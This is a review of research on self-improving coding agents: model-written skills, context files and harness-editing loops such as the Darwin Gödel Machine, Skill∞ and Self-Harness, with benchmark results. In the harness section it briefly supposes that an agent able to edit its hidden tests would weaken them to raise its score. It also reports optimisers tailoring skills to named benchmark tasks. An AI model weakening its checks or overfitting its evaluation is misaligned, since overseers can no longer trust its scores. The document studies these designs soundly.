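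Other experiments found smaller effects. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills written in one pass lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 23.9% and raised GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 32.2%. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one-pass skills lowered GPT-6 Luna's score from 45.5% to 42.9%. One-pass skills therefore do not always lower scores, but in each of these tests models scored at least 12 points lower with them than with human-written skills.

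### Context files written by models and by developers

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written and model-written context files on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had already added a context file to the repository. Four agents attempted each task once with no context file, once with the developers' file and once with a model-written file. The team generated the model-written files with each harness's own command for creating them. These are the success rates.

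| Agent's model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files beat the model-written ones by 4.2 points on average (p = 0.038). If the two kinds of file were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The developers' files beat having no file by 2.4 points, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.21), and the model-written files did not differ significantly from no file either (p = 0.37). These results are some evidence that developers write better context files than models do, but no clear evidence that either kind makes agents more successful. Even the first finding is tentative, because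 the team made four such comparisons and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

Model-written context files changed the average success rate by only half a percentage point on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from well-known projects without developer-written context files. Khatri's smaller experiment also found no measurable effect of context files on correctness.

The model-written files mostly repeated what the agent could already find. Nearly all the files by three of the four models contained an overview of the code, yet agents did not reach the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted all other documentation from the projects and repeated the test with every agent except Claude Code. This time, the model-written files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. A model can thus write a useful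 summary of a project, but the summary helps an agent only if the project lacks other documentation.

Agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code when given a file, which helps explain why model-written files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%. Deleting the advice on testing from these files cut GPT-5.2's cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 on the 138 tasks, with no significant change in accuracy. The experiment measured only whether the code worked, so it provides little evidence about files meant to enforce a project's style.

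Using a stronger model to write the files did not reliably help. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them for the two weaker models, success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on the 138 tasks.

Feedback made a clearer difference in *FreeEvolve* (2026), which tested versions of a skill for improving other agents. A model rewrote the skill without seeing any results from using it, and a search that used such results produced another version. The search's version beat the original skill by 6.9 points on average and beat the model's rewrite in every environment tested.

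### Skills distilled from an agent's own runs

An agent can learn from practice by solving a task and then writing down how it did so. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent of the same name on 75 SkillsBench tasks. The agent first attempts each task without skills. If a run is usable, the agent turns it into a skill, often with a script, and tests any code it has written. It then attempts the same task five more times with the skill.

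With GPT-5.5 as its model, MUSE-Autoskill scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own skills and 59.7% with human-written ones. The 53.4% counts 28 tasks as zero because they had no usable run. On the other 47 tasks, it scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with the human-written ones.

Lin and colleagues take the result on the 47 tasks as a sign that generated skills can match or exceed human guidance once an agent has a successful run to learn from. But MUSE-Autoskill wrote each skill from its own work on the same task it was tested on, while the human authors wrote theirs without seeing any such run. The published averages also imply that the agent scored zero on the remaining 28 tasks without skills and about 24% with human skills. MUSE-Autoskill's own skills made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve at least sometimes, while human skills also helped it solve tasks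 it had failed without them.

The generated skills also helped Hermes, another agent running on the same model. Hermes scored 37.2% without skills, 48.0% with human-written skills and 51.9% with skills from MUSE-Autoskill. One MUSE-Autoskill skill, for a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance, raised Hermes's success rate on that task from 20% to 60%. It contained the control equation, tuning advice and the file format that the tests required. Skills written by Codex in the same way did not help Hermes.

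On SkillLearnBench, a benchmark with 100 problems, human-written skills had a much larger advantage. MUSE-Autoskill scored 43% without skills, 48% with skills it generated itself and 72% with human-written skills.

### Skills refined on tests the system writes itself

Yan and colleagues' OpenSkill system can create skills without a successful run or a benchmark score. It reads the task and searches documentation, code repositories and the web for relevant knowledge. One model session drafts the skills, while another writes tests based on facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. For up to three rounds, the system tries out the skills, looks for the cause of any failed test and revises the skills. If the cause is missing knowledge, it searches again.

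With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting skills scored 43.6% on SkillsBench, compared with 44.5% for human-written skills. With GPT-5.2, they scored 42.1%, compared with 44.8% for human-written skills. Both models scored at least 17 points higher with the generated skills than with no skills. The self-written tests covered 88.9% of what the real tests were meant to check, which helps to explain why practising on them worked.

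The overall scores were nearly tied, but the results differed widely between fields. With Claude, OpenSkill's generated skills scored 59.9% in software, compared with 38.8% for human-written skills, but scored zero in manufacturing, where human-written skills scored 46.7%. With GPT-5.2, generated skills scored 27.9% on health tasks and human-written skills scored 90.0%. Some of these fields contain only a few tasks, so the figures for each field are unreliable, but the two kinds of skills clearly did not solve the same tasks.

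OpenSkill filtered its searches to avoid finding the benchmark's answers. However, it wrote its skills for each test task with access to that task's exact instruction and files. This is fair for a user who needs one task done, but it doesn't show that the skills would help with another task of the same type.

### Skills revised after scored attempts

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses real test results to write and revise a skill. It starts with four different plans for a training task and has a separate agent try each one. The system compares the runs that passed with those that failed, and writes a skill containing what the successful agents did differently. It then gives the skill to four new agents and checks where the skill misleads them or where they fail to open it. Finally, it patches these faults and leaves the rest of the skill alone.

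An auditor with no memory of the earlier work checks each version. It looks for copied filenames and values, claims that no run supports, and scripts that agents ignore. On a task about redacting papers, for example, the first version described the right method but left out a script that the method needed. Adding the script raised the success rate from 20% to 100%.

On 83 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, agents scored 29.9% without skills and 43.6% with human-written ones. With SkillEvolver's skills, they scored 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two. As a control, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues adapted Anthropic's skill-creator to work without a person. It could use the same training tasks as SkillEvolver, including their tests and reference solutions, but models graded its practice runs. Agents using its skills scored only 33.9%, so access to the training materials was not enough by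 itself.

SkillEvolver did better than human skills on 24 of the 83 tasks, worse on 21 and the same on 38. It led by 13 points on average because its wins were larger than its losses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that human skills usually did better on tasks that depended on a specialised language or convention.

Tao and colleagues later ran SkillEvolver on the same 83 tasks with Codex and GPT-6 Luna. This time, human skills scored 56.4% and SkillEvolver's scored 54.5%, so SkillEvolver's earlier lead doesn't hold for every model and harness.

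### Skill∞: improving the instructions for writing skills

SkillEvolver follows a fixed procedure that people designed. In Skill∞, the procedure is a skill that the system can revise. Tao and colleagues call it a meta-skill, with the same role as a meta-prompt. The improver is an agent with the same model and harness as the agent that does the tasks. To improve a skill, it repeats these steps.

1. It reads the record of earlier versions and their scores.
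2. It runs the current skill on training tasks and uses the traces to find the cause of a failure.
3. It writes one or two revised versions, each with a predicted effect and a result that would prove the prediction wrong.
4. An evaluation tool scores the new versions on validation tasks.
5. A reviewer with a fresh context rejects any version that makes no real change, that agents never open or that they cannot use.
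6. The improver chooses the version to continue from, or stops.

The improver can write up to four new versions of each skill. Every skill starts from a template that identifies the task and gives only general advice, such as checking the output. The starting meta-skill, by contrast, is a substantial hand-written text made up of a main instruction file, three reference files and a Python script. It explains the six steps, how to analyse a trace and how to interpret scores.

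The system then applies the same steps to the meta-skill. To score a version m, it uses m to improve several skills and averages the gains:

M(m) = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q ∈ Q} [S(s*_q; T_q) − S(s⁰_q; T_q)]

Here Q is a set of skill-improvement jobs, s⁰_q is the starting skill for job q, s*_q is the skill the improver produces by following m, and S is the average score on the job's tasks T_q. The improver cannot change how the system calculates scores.

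The most important revision changed the rule for ties. The original meta-skill allowed the improver to choose a new version that scored no higher than the old one, as long as the change addressed a known failure. In one case, the improver had accepted two versions in a row while the same failure persisted, so it rewrote the rule to require evidence in the trace that the agent had made progress on that failure. The meta-skill's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. In later use, the improver chose 54% of the tied versions, down from 83% under the original rule.

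With GPT-6 Luna, skills from the revised meta-skill scored 60.7% on the 83 tasks, compared with 56.4% for human skills and 45.5% for no skills. When Tao and colleagues replaced the revised meta-skill with the original hand-written one in an ablation, the score fell to 55.9%, about level with human skills. The hand-written meta-skill thus accounted for 10.4 of the 15.2 points gained over no skills, and Skill∞'s revision of it accounted for the other 4.8.

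Revising the meta-skill used about as many tokens as improving 11 ordinary skills. Spread over the 83 skills, this added less than 15% to the tokens used for each.

### Where human skills still win

The overall scores conceal large differences between fields.

| Field | Tasks | No skills | Human skills | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
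| Media | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

In cybersecurity, Skill∞ did no better than an agent without skills, and in finance it did slightly worse. Revising the meta-skill helped a little in finance but lowered the scores in cybersecurity and natural science by about three points each.

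This may be because these fields depend more on facts that an agent can't work out from its failures. One finance task in Li and colleagues' tests required agents to compare the holdings that investment funds report to the US regulator. No agent solved it without skills. With a curated skill that explained how to find the reports and how they are laid out, the average pass rate rose to 68.5%, which fits the headroom account.

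Five mathematics tasks account for about 3.1 points of Skill∞'s 4.3-point lead across all 83 tasks. Skill∞ led by 52 points on those five tasks and by about 1.3 points on the other 78.

Chance could also explain a lead of this size. If the difference between the two success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average difference is 0.4/√83 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points, about as large as the lead itself.

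Skill∞ also led with GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% to 61.2%) and with another harness, OpenCode (56.9% to 53.3%). These results make it less likely that the lead came from random variation between runs, but they don't show that it would carry over to new tasks, because the tasks were the same. Human skills remained ahead in natural science in both tests. They led in cybersecurity only with GPT-5.6 Luna and in finance only with OpenCode.

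Tao and colleagues also grouped the tasks by whether the agent could solve them alone or with human skills. On tasks that the agent never solved alone but passed at least 40% of the time with human skills, it averaged 58.5% with human skills and 29.2% with Skill∞. On the 19 tasks that it never solved alone or with human skills, it reached 30.5% with Skill∞. This grouping exaggerates the contrast because it is based partly on the scores with human skills. Still, an agent with both kinds of skill might solve more tasks than an agent with only one, if it opened the right skill.

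### How close the practice tasks were to the test tasks

SkillEvolver and Skill∞ used the same training tasks. Each is a generated variant of one test task, with new data and filenames and sometimes a different subject, but with the same test format and form of output. In the calendar example, the test task might be to turn a conference programme into a file with six named columns, and the training variant would ask for the same six columns from a different programme. Learning the column names would give a skill a clear advantage on the test task, although a skill that memorised the talks would fail.

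The systems could also read the tests and reference solutions for the training tasks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues allowed SkillEvolver to read a task's tests if its runs left something unclear, and the reference solution if the tests did not resolve it. In Skill∞, the starting meta-skill tells the improver to read the tests' source code and to consult the reference solution as needed.

In one example from Tao and colleagues, the task was to export the parts of a 3D scene, and the tests rejected the agent's files because it had grouped the parts incorrectly. The improver found the correct grouping rule in the program that had generated the expected answers, and added the rule and a matching script to the skill. The agent then passed all five test attempts, after failing every attempt with the starting skill. The rule is reusable and doesn't contain the answer to the test task, but a human author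 without access to that program would have had to guess it.

To prevent copying, SkillEvolver blocked access to the test tasks and the curated skills, and its auditor searched for filenames and values from the training data. A skill could still be tailored to the benchmark in other ways. On a task about planning household actions, the first skill was correct, but agents never opened it. The second version had a new description that named the SkillsBench task and warned of a particular syntax error. All five agents then opened the skill, and the success rate rose from zero to 100%.

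Training could make an agent perform worse when the training task differed more from the test task. SkillEvolver trained on a medical intake form and learned to leave a field blank if the description did not mention it. The test used a California small-claims form, where some boxes need a "no" even when the description doesn't mention them. The agent passed all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with one. A second round of training on the medical form strengthened the bad rule.

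These results are therefore most relevant to a user who repeatedly does the same kind of job and has a test for each one, such as a company that produces the same report from new figures every week. They provide much less evidence about skills for a broad class of tasks, the kind that human authors write for SkillsBench.

### What the human authors knew

Li and colleagues required contributors to write skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or their own experience. An automatic check rejected skills that contained a task's filenames, special numbers or expected outputs. The human authors faced a restriction that the optimisers did not, since an optimiser could learn from tests that closely resembled the final ones.

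But the human skills were not entirely independent of the tasks. Contributors had to run agents with and without the skills before submitting a task, so they could see whether the skills worked. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks that gained most and found skills that specified the exact file format the tests inspect, and descriptions that closely matched the task. They screened only the task instructions for machine-written text, so a model may have partly written some of the "human" skills.

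The next table lists the information available to each generator and its result. The last column is the generated skills' score minus the human skills' score in the same experiment.

| Generated skills | Information available | Difference from human skills |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass skills in Li and colleagues | The test task's instruction and files | −26 to −36 points |
| MUSE-Autoskill | The agent's own runs on the test task | −6 points |
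| OpenSkill | The test task's instruction and files, the web, self-written tests | −1 to −3 points |
| SkillEvolver | Scored attempts on a close variant, with its tests and solution | +13 points, or −2 in the later test |
| Skill∞ | The same, with a revised meta-skill | +4 points |

The models and task sets differ between rows, so the exact differences are not comparable. Generated skills generally did better when their generator could practise and learn from the results. On this evidence, optimised skills can match the benchmark's human-written skills on average when training tasks closely resemble the real ones.

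None of these experiments gave human authors the training variants, tests and failed runs that the automatic methods had, so it is unknown whether those methods can match a person with the same material. A specialist who had seen the household-planning agents ignore a correct skill could have rewritten the skill's description in a few minutes.

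## What people still write in a self-improving agent

In Skill∞, every skill starts from a nearly empty template, but the instructions for improving skills started as a long hand-written text. Other self-improving agents also often start from a tiny seed, while people write detailed instructions for how they change.

For the calendar agent, a developer might have to write the seed, a task description that defines a finished repair, and a diagnosis template, a meta-prompt for turning failed runs into a proposed change. The developer also needs rules for what the improver may edit and which edits to keep, and a judge prompt if the work can't be checked with automatic tests. In real systems, ordinary code sometimes replaces one of these texts, but someone has to write that code too.

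The agent can usually revise some of these texts, but not the ones that determine its score. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) describes a run of model M with harness H in environment E as

τ ∼ Run(M, H, E), y = J(τ)

Here τ is the record of the run and J is the final assessment, which produces the score y. The agent may revise H, including any checks it makes on its own work, but not J. The calendar agent could add a step that tests each repair before submitting it, but it could not edit the hidden tests. If it could, the easiest way to raise its score would be to weaken the tests.

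### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each new version on programming tasks instead. The underlying model's weights stay fixed.

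The seed agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another that could only show or overwrite a whole file. A short task prompt gave the location of the code, the problem to solve and the way to run the project's tests.

In each round, the system picks an existing agent and gives a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the record of one of that agent's failures to diagnose. The diagnosis template is fixed and much longer than the agent's own task prompt. A condensed version follows.

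```
[Summary of the agent's files, with advice on changing them]
Agent's code:            {code}
[Task: find one detailed plan to improve general coding ability]
Log of the failed run:   {md_log}
Problem to solve:        {github_issue}
Agent's attempted fix:   {predicted_patch}
Hidden tests:            {test_patch}
Test results:            {eval_log}
[Required format of the reply]
```

The summary at the top includes warnings that the improver should not write loops that might never end, build in details of one project, or force the agent to use a tool at a fixed point. For one of the two benchmarks, the researchers added rules about the format of tool descriptions, including the level at which the word "required" must appear. The developers probably wrote rules this specific after earlier versions broke, and if so, the template passes on some of their experience.

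The reply has five parts: a summary of the run, a list of possible improvements, the one improvement chosen, a suggestion for building it, and a description of it written as a GitHub issue, the form in which programmers report bugs and request features. The system passes the last two to the coding agent, which then does its ordinary job, but on its own code. A different model, o1, decides what to improve, following a template that people wrote. Zhang, Hu and colleagues see no fundamental reason the agent couldn't do this diagnosis itself, but they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models then available.

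People also wrote the rule for choosing which agent to change next. The system keeps an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, which was about half of the versions it generated on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub. An agent with score α_i and n_i working descendants of the first generation gets the weight

w_i = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n_i)

and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and already has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another solves only 30% but has no children, so its weight is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next one to change, because nobody has yet explored what it could lead to. The DGM cannot edit this rule.

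After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, about as many as the best human-designed open-source agent whose result the benchmark's team had reproduced. It could view selected lines, replace a single passage, and have a model choose among several of its attempts. The researchers ran a second search on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and compared the full system with simpler versions.

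| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents write the changes added another 11. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, so the hand-written rules for keeping and choosing agents mattered at least as much as the agent's growing skill. The Polyglot differences amount to only a few tasks (10 points is five tasks), though the full system was fairly stable over three searches, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The diagnosis template stayed the same in all these comparisons, although a later experiment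 replaced it.

The scores in the table come from tasks that the search used. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The diagnosis template contains the hidden tests, so an agent could also have memorised answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Memorised SWE-bench answers also could not explain why the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

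Transfer to other models was less consistent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one point on Polyglot when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead.

Later work has also revised the selection rule, replacing one human design with another. According to Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure taken over a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

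### Symbolic Learning and templates that also score

The DGM's diagnosis template takes in test results and produces only an explanation and a plan. In *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024) use a template to produce the score as well. Their agent is a series of steps, each with its own prompts and tools, and the system can revise the steps, their order, and their prompts and tools. The procedure imitates neural network training in words, much as TextGrad does.

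The first template, P_loss, turns the trace τ of a run into an assessment:

L = LLM(P_loss(τ))

The evaluation prompt has six parts. The task description, the input and the trace change from case to case, while the worked examples, the list of principles and the required output format are the same for every task. The model returns comments and a number. A developer can include the correct answer if there is one. The system also works without it, but then the model's assessment is the only measure of success.

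A second template passes criticism backwards from the last step to the first. For each step, the model considers how well the step did its own job and how well it prepared the next one.

The model makes the edits using a third group of templates. The researchers wrote a separate one for each part of a prompt, such as its examples or its output format. For tools, the first prompt asks the model to decide whether to improve, delete or create a tool, and other prompts have it carry out the decision. The template for reordering steps begins by explaining the language in which developers define the agent.

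The agent can therefore change almost everything about how it works, but people write every instruction for making those changes. If the fixed principles in P_loss leave out something users care about, such as whether a report cites its sources, the criticism and the edits will probably ignore it too. In the DGM, a badly worded diagnosis wastes a round, but the tests still show whether the new agent is better.

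Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) changes less of the agent than Self-Harness does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-Harness, say that methods like ACE evolve the context for later model calls, while Self-Harness edits the harness itself.

### Self-Harness and its acceptance rule

Self-Harness uses no stronger model to diagnose failures, so the surrounding text and code have to guide the agent's own model as it proposes edits.

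For Terminal-Bench, the seed was a system prompt of two short paragraphs. It told the model what kind of environment it was in and instructed it to inspect and edit files with its tools and not to assume that data existed unless it had found it. The agent had basic file and command tools but no skills or sub-agents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a file with a separate function for each thing the model could change, including the opening instruction, the instructions for checking results and recovering from errors, and a limit on tool calls that was initially switched off. The model could edit only this file.

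The system labels each failed run with what the tests rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general kind of behaviour it was. It groups failures only if all three labels match. The model then receives the groups instead of the raw logs, along with behaviour to preserve and a record of earlier edits. Its proposed edits must differ from one another, and it may skip a group if no change to the harness seems likely to help.

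The acceptance rule compares each edited harness with the current one. Let Δ_in be the change in the number of passes on the held-in tasks, whose failures the model has seen, and Δ_out the change on the held-out tasks, whose traces it has not. The system accepts an edit if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0

With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, the starting harness passed 37 of 86 held-in attempts and 17 of 42 held-out attempts. Suppose the model proposes an instruction to create the required output file early, and the counts become 40 and 17. The system accepts this edit because the held-in count rose and the held-out count did not fall. Suppose instead that an edit has the agent explore longer before it writes anything, and the counts become 44 and 16. The system rejects this edit because the held-out count fell, even though the total rose by six, twice as much as with the first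 edit.

This rule blocks edits that help only on the tasks the model has studied. It is less good at blocking useless ones. If an edit has no effect at all, chance alone moves each count up or down with equal probability. Suppose each count has a 10% chance of staying exactly the same. Then each has a 55% chance of not falling, and the probability that the edit passes is

0.55² − 0.10² ≈ 0.29

The subtracted term is the case where neither count changes. Running each task more often would do little to lower this figure, because the rule depends on the direction of the change, not its size, but it would make harmful edits easier to catch. The system also tests edits one at a time and merges all that pass, so two edits that work separately could interfere with each other, at least until the next round of tests.

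MiniMax's final harness for Terminal-Bench kept three edits. Two are those already described, about early output files and unproductive tool calls, and the third corrects the labels the harness uses for images. On a task that involved counting the tokens in a dataset, the original agent explored the data and finished without writing an answer file. With the new harness, the agent found the right part of the data, wrote the count to the file and read it back.

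Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a different weakness. In one run it wrote a required script, failed several times to edit it, and then deleted it. An accepted edit now responds to a tool error by inserting a message that instructs the model to create any missing file. These are the pass rates over all tasks, before and after.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
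| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

Several of these gains are far too large to be due to chance, especially GLM-5's 40.6 points on AppWorld. The smallest gain is weaker evidence: GLM-5 rose from 48.5% to 50.0% on the held-out part of SWE-bench Verified, which is one extra pass in 66 attempts. The results also come from bare starting harnesses, which leave a lot of room for improvement, so they don't show how much Self-Harness would add to a harness that engineers had already refined.

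### HarnessFlow and its library

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with more material, giving the improver a library of 21 Python modules along with a working agent. Some modules shorten long tool outputs or keep notes, others run the agent's main loop, and others check that a tool call has the right arguments. The improver can copy a module into the new harness, adapt it or ignore it.

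HarnessFlow uses Codex, OpenAI's mature coding agent, running GPT-5.5, to edit harnesses for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. One agent therefore improves another, unlike in Self-Harness. In each search, Codex made 15 attempts and could read the code, scores and traces of all earlier versions.

A hand-written rule decides which version it works on next. From the five highest-scoring versions, the system chooses version i with probability

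π(i) = (1 − ε)P_exploit(i) + εP_explore(i)

P_exploit gives more weight to versions with high scores, and P_explore gives more weight to versions with few direct descendants. By default ε is 0.35, so scores matter more than the number of descendants. Hong and colleagues repeated the search with parts of this design removed. The table gives the scores on held-out tasks for two benchmarks: TAU2-bench, where an agent interacts with a simulated user, and AppWorld.

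| Version | TAU2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, no search | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Full HarnessFlow | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Without the library | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Chooses by score alone (ε = 0) | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Chooses by number of descendants alone (ε = 1) | 72.8% | 79.8% |

The library added four points on TAU2-bench, practically nothing on AppWorld, and 0.6 points on a third benchmark, BigCodeBench-Hard. Averaged over the three, the search gained 10.3 points with the library and 8.6 without it, so Codex found most of the improvement on its own. A strong coding model can probably write a note store or an argument check when the traces show a need for one. On both benchmarks in the table, the rule for choosing versions mattered more than the library. The researchers ran each finished harness five times, but this doesn't measure how much results would vary across repeated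 searches, so a difference of a few points between two searches is uncertain.

Across six benchmarks, HarnessFlow's final harnesses averaged 69.5%, compared with 58.6% for the starting ones and 64.8% for Codex, the best of four agents that engineers built by hand. All used GPT-5.4-mini for this comparison. HarnessFlow's harnesses also cost less per task than the hand-built agents, not counting the cost of the search. But HarnessFlow produced a separate harness for each benchmark, using about 100 of that benchmark's tasks, while the hand-built agents are general products. A developer who tuned one of those products on the same tasks might have closed some of the gap.

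### Loops that train weights

Besides changing its harness, a model can improve itself by rewriting its own weights or improving the process that trains its successor. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" can refer to either of these as well (Weng, 2026, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*). These loops also need templates, because something has to prompt the model to produce its training data.

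An early example is *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which gave a model with 540 billion parameters questions without answers and a few solved examples written by people. The model generated 32 solutions to each question, and the system kept those that reached the most common answer as training data. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and leaves a 20% tip. Two of three solutions reached $108 and were kept, while the third left out the appetizer and reached $96.

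Majority voting replaces a judge prompt here. The most common answer can be wrong, but the researchers found that it was more likely to be correct when more solutions agreed on it. Training raised the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting used both before and after. On DROP, a reading test that requires calculation, the score rose from 78.2% to 83.0%.

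The templates also shaped the training data. Huang and colleagues put each solution into four formats so that the model would not depend on one style of prompt. The formats varied in whether they included solved examples and whether they showed the reasoning or only the answer. One format ended the question with "Let's think step by step." Ordinary code found the answers by looking for the words "The answer is", which the hand-written examples had taught the model to use.

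The team then replaced the human examples with ones the model generated. They gave the model a question followed by "Let's think step by step" and used its reasoning as examples for other questions. This approach scored 74.2% on GSM8K, almost equal to the 74.4% that the original model reached with human examples and majority voting. In earlier work, the phrase alone had scored 43.0%, or 70.1% with majority voting. The approach still needed this one hand-written sentence, which APE had also relied on for its training data.

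Huang and colleagues also had the model write new questions. They showed it several existing ones in random order, let it continue the list, and kept the new questions for which its answers mostly agreed with each other. People still had to supply the first questions and decide that agreement was a good enough test.

### Which parts come from people

The next table sets out what people supplied in each system.

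| System | Seed | Guidance for the improver | Rule for changes | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Two tools and a task prompt | Diagnosis template | Keep any agent that can still edit code | Benchmark tests |
| Symbolic Learning | First prompts, tools and order of steps | Templates for criticism and for each kind of edit | Edit prompts, tools and steps | Assessment template, with or without correct answers |
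| Self-Harness | Short prompt and basic tools | Scheme for grouping failures, demand for small and distinct edits | Neither count may fall and one must rise | Benchmark tests |
| HarnessFlow | The benchmark's own agent | Library of reusable modules | Choose by score and number of descendants | Tests, or a model judge on two benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | Solved examples, or one sentence | None | Train on majority answers | Majority vote |

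The seed is the easiest part to shrink. Two of the agent systems deliberately used a minimal one, and Huang and colleagues reduced the examples to a sentence. Scoring is the least flexible part, since people chose how to measure success in all five systems, even where a model assigned the score. The table leaves out task descriptions, which people also had to write, though most came with the benchmarks.

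### How much the seed matters

Even a short seed may affect where the search ends up. In a small test in HarnessFlow, Hong and colleagues repeated the search starting from OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent, instead of each benchmark's own simple agent. Before the search, OpenHands averaged 56.3% across TAU2-bench, AppWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard, slightly more than the simple agents' 54.8%. After the search, the simple agents were ahead, averaging 65.0% to OpenHands' 62.6%.

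On AppWorld, the two seeds scored almost six points apart, but the searches ended about a point apart. Most of the final difference came from TAU2-bench, where OpenHands started ahead but finished behind. A more elaborate agent may be harder to rework in 15 attempts, but only one search was run from each seed, so luck could also explain the difference.

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the seed more directly. The agents played five kinds of task in BabyAI, a grid world where a player sees only its surroundings and must find, carry and place objects. A plain prompt listed the task and the possible actions, and a guided prompt added hand-written knowledge about what ends a task and how to navigate. The team tested one agent with a single prompt and a history of its last 16 steps, and another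 that used one prompt to describe the scene and a second to choose an action.

The search works like the loops above. A model reads complete games, attributes mistakes to particular prompts, and ranks the problems by severity. A second model rewrites the prompt at fault. The system then tests the new version on the games used for the search and on a separate set, and keeps it only if it improves results on both. These are the average success rates on new games, using the best search settings for each agent.

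| Agent | Starting prompt | Before search | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Plain | 29.3% | 49.0% |
| One prompt | Guided | 58.5% | not tested |
| Separate description and action | Plain | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| Separate description and action | Guided | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Both agents scored higher with the hand-written guided prompt before any search than with the plain prompt after twenty rounds of search. The guidance was a few lines from someone who understood the game. The difference was more than nine points for the single-prompt agent but only about three for the two-prompt agent, which is within the variation between runs.

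The agent with the better seed also gained more, 13.7 points compared with 2.4, but 94% of its gain came from a single task, PutNext, in which the player has to put one object next to another. The guided prompt was far from tuned for that task. It had succeeded in only 8.3% of games, and the search raised this to 72.5%. On the two tasks where the guided prompt already did very well, the search accepted few changes or none. The larger gain therefore does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that optimisers struggle to improve prompts people have already tuned.

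One possible explanation is that the search needs some successes to learn from. If every game fails, a slightly better prompt and a slightly worse one both score zero, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. A guided prompt that leads to occasional wins makes such differences measurable. This explanation fits the single-prompt agent, which won only about one in 20 PutNext games during the search and never improved on that task. However, the experiment does not isolate this cause, and the large gain also depended on how strict the acceptance rule was.

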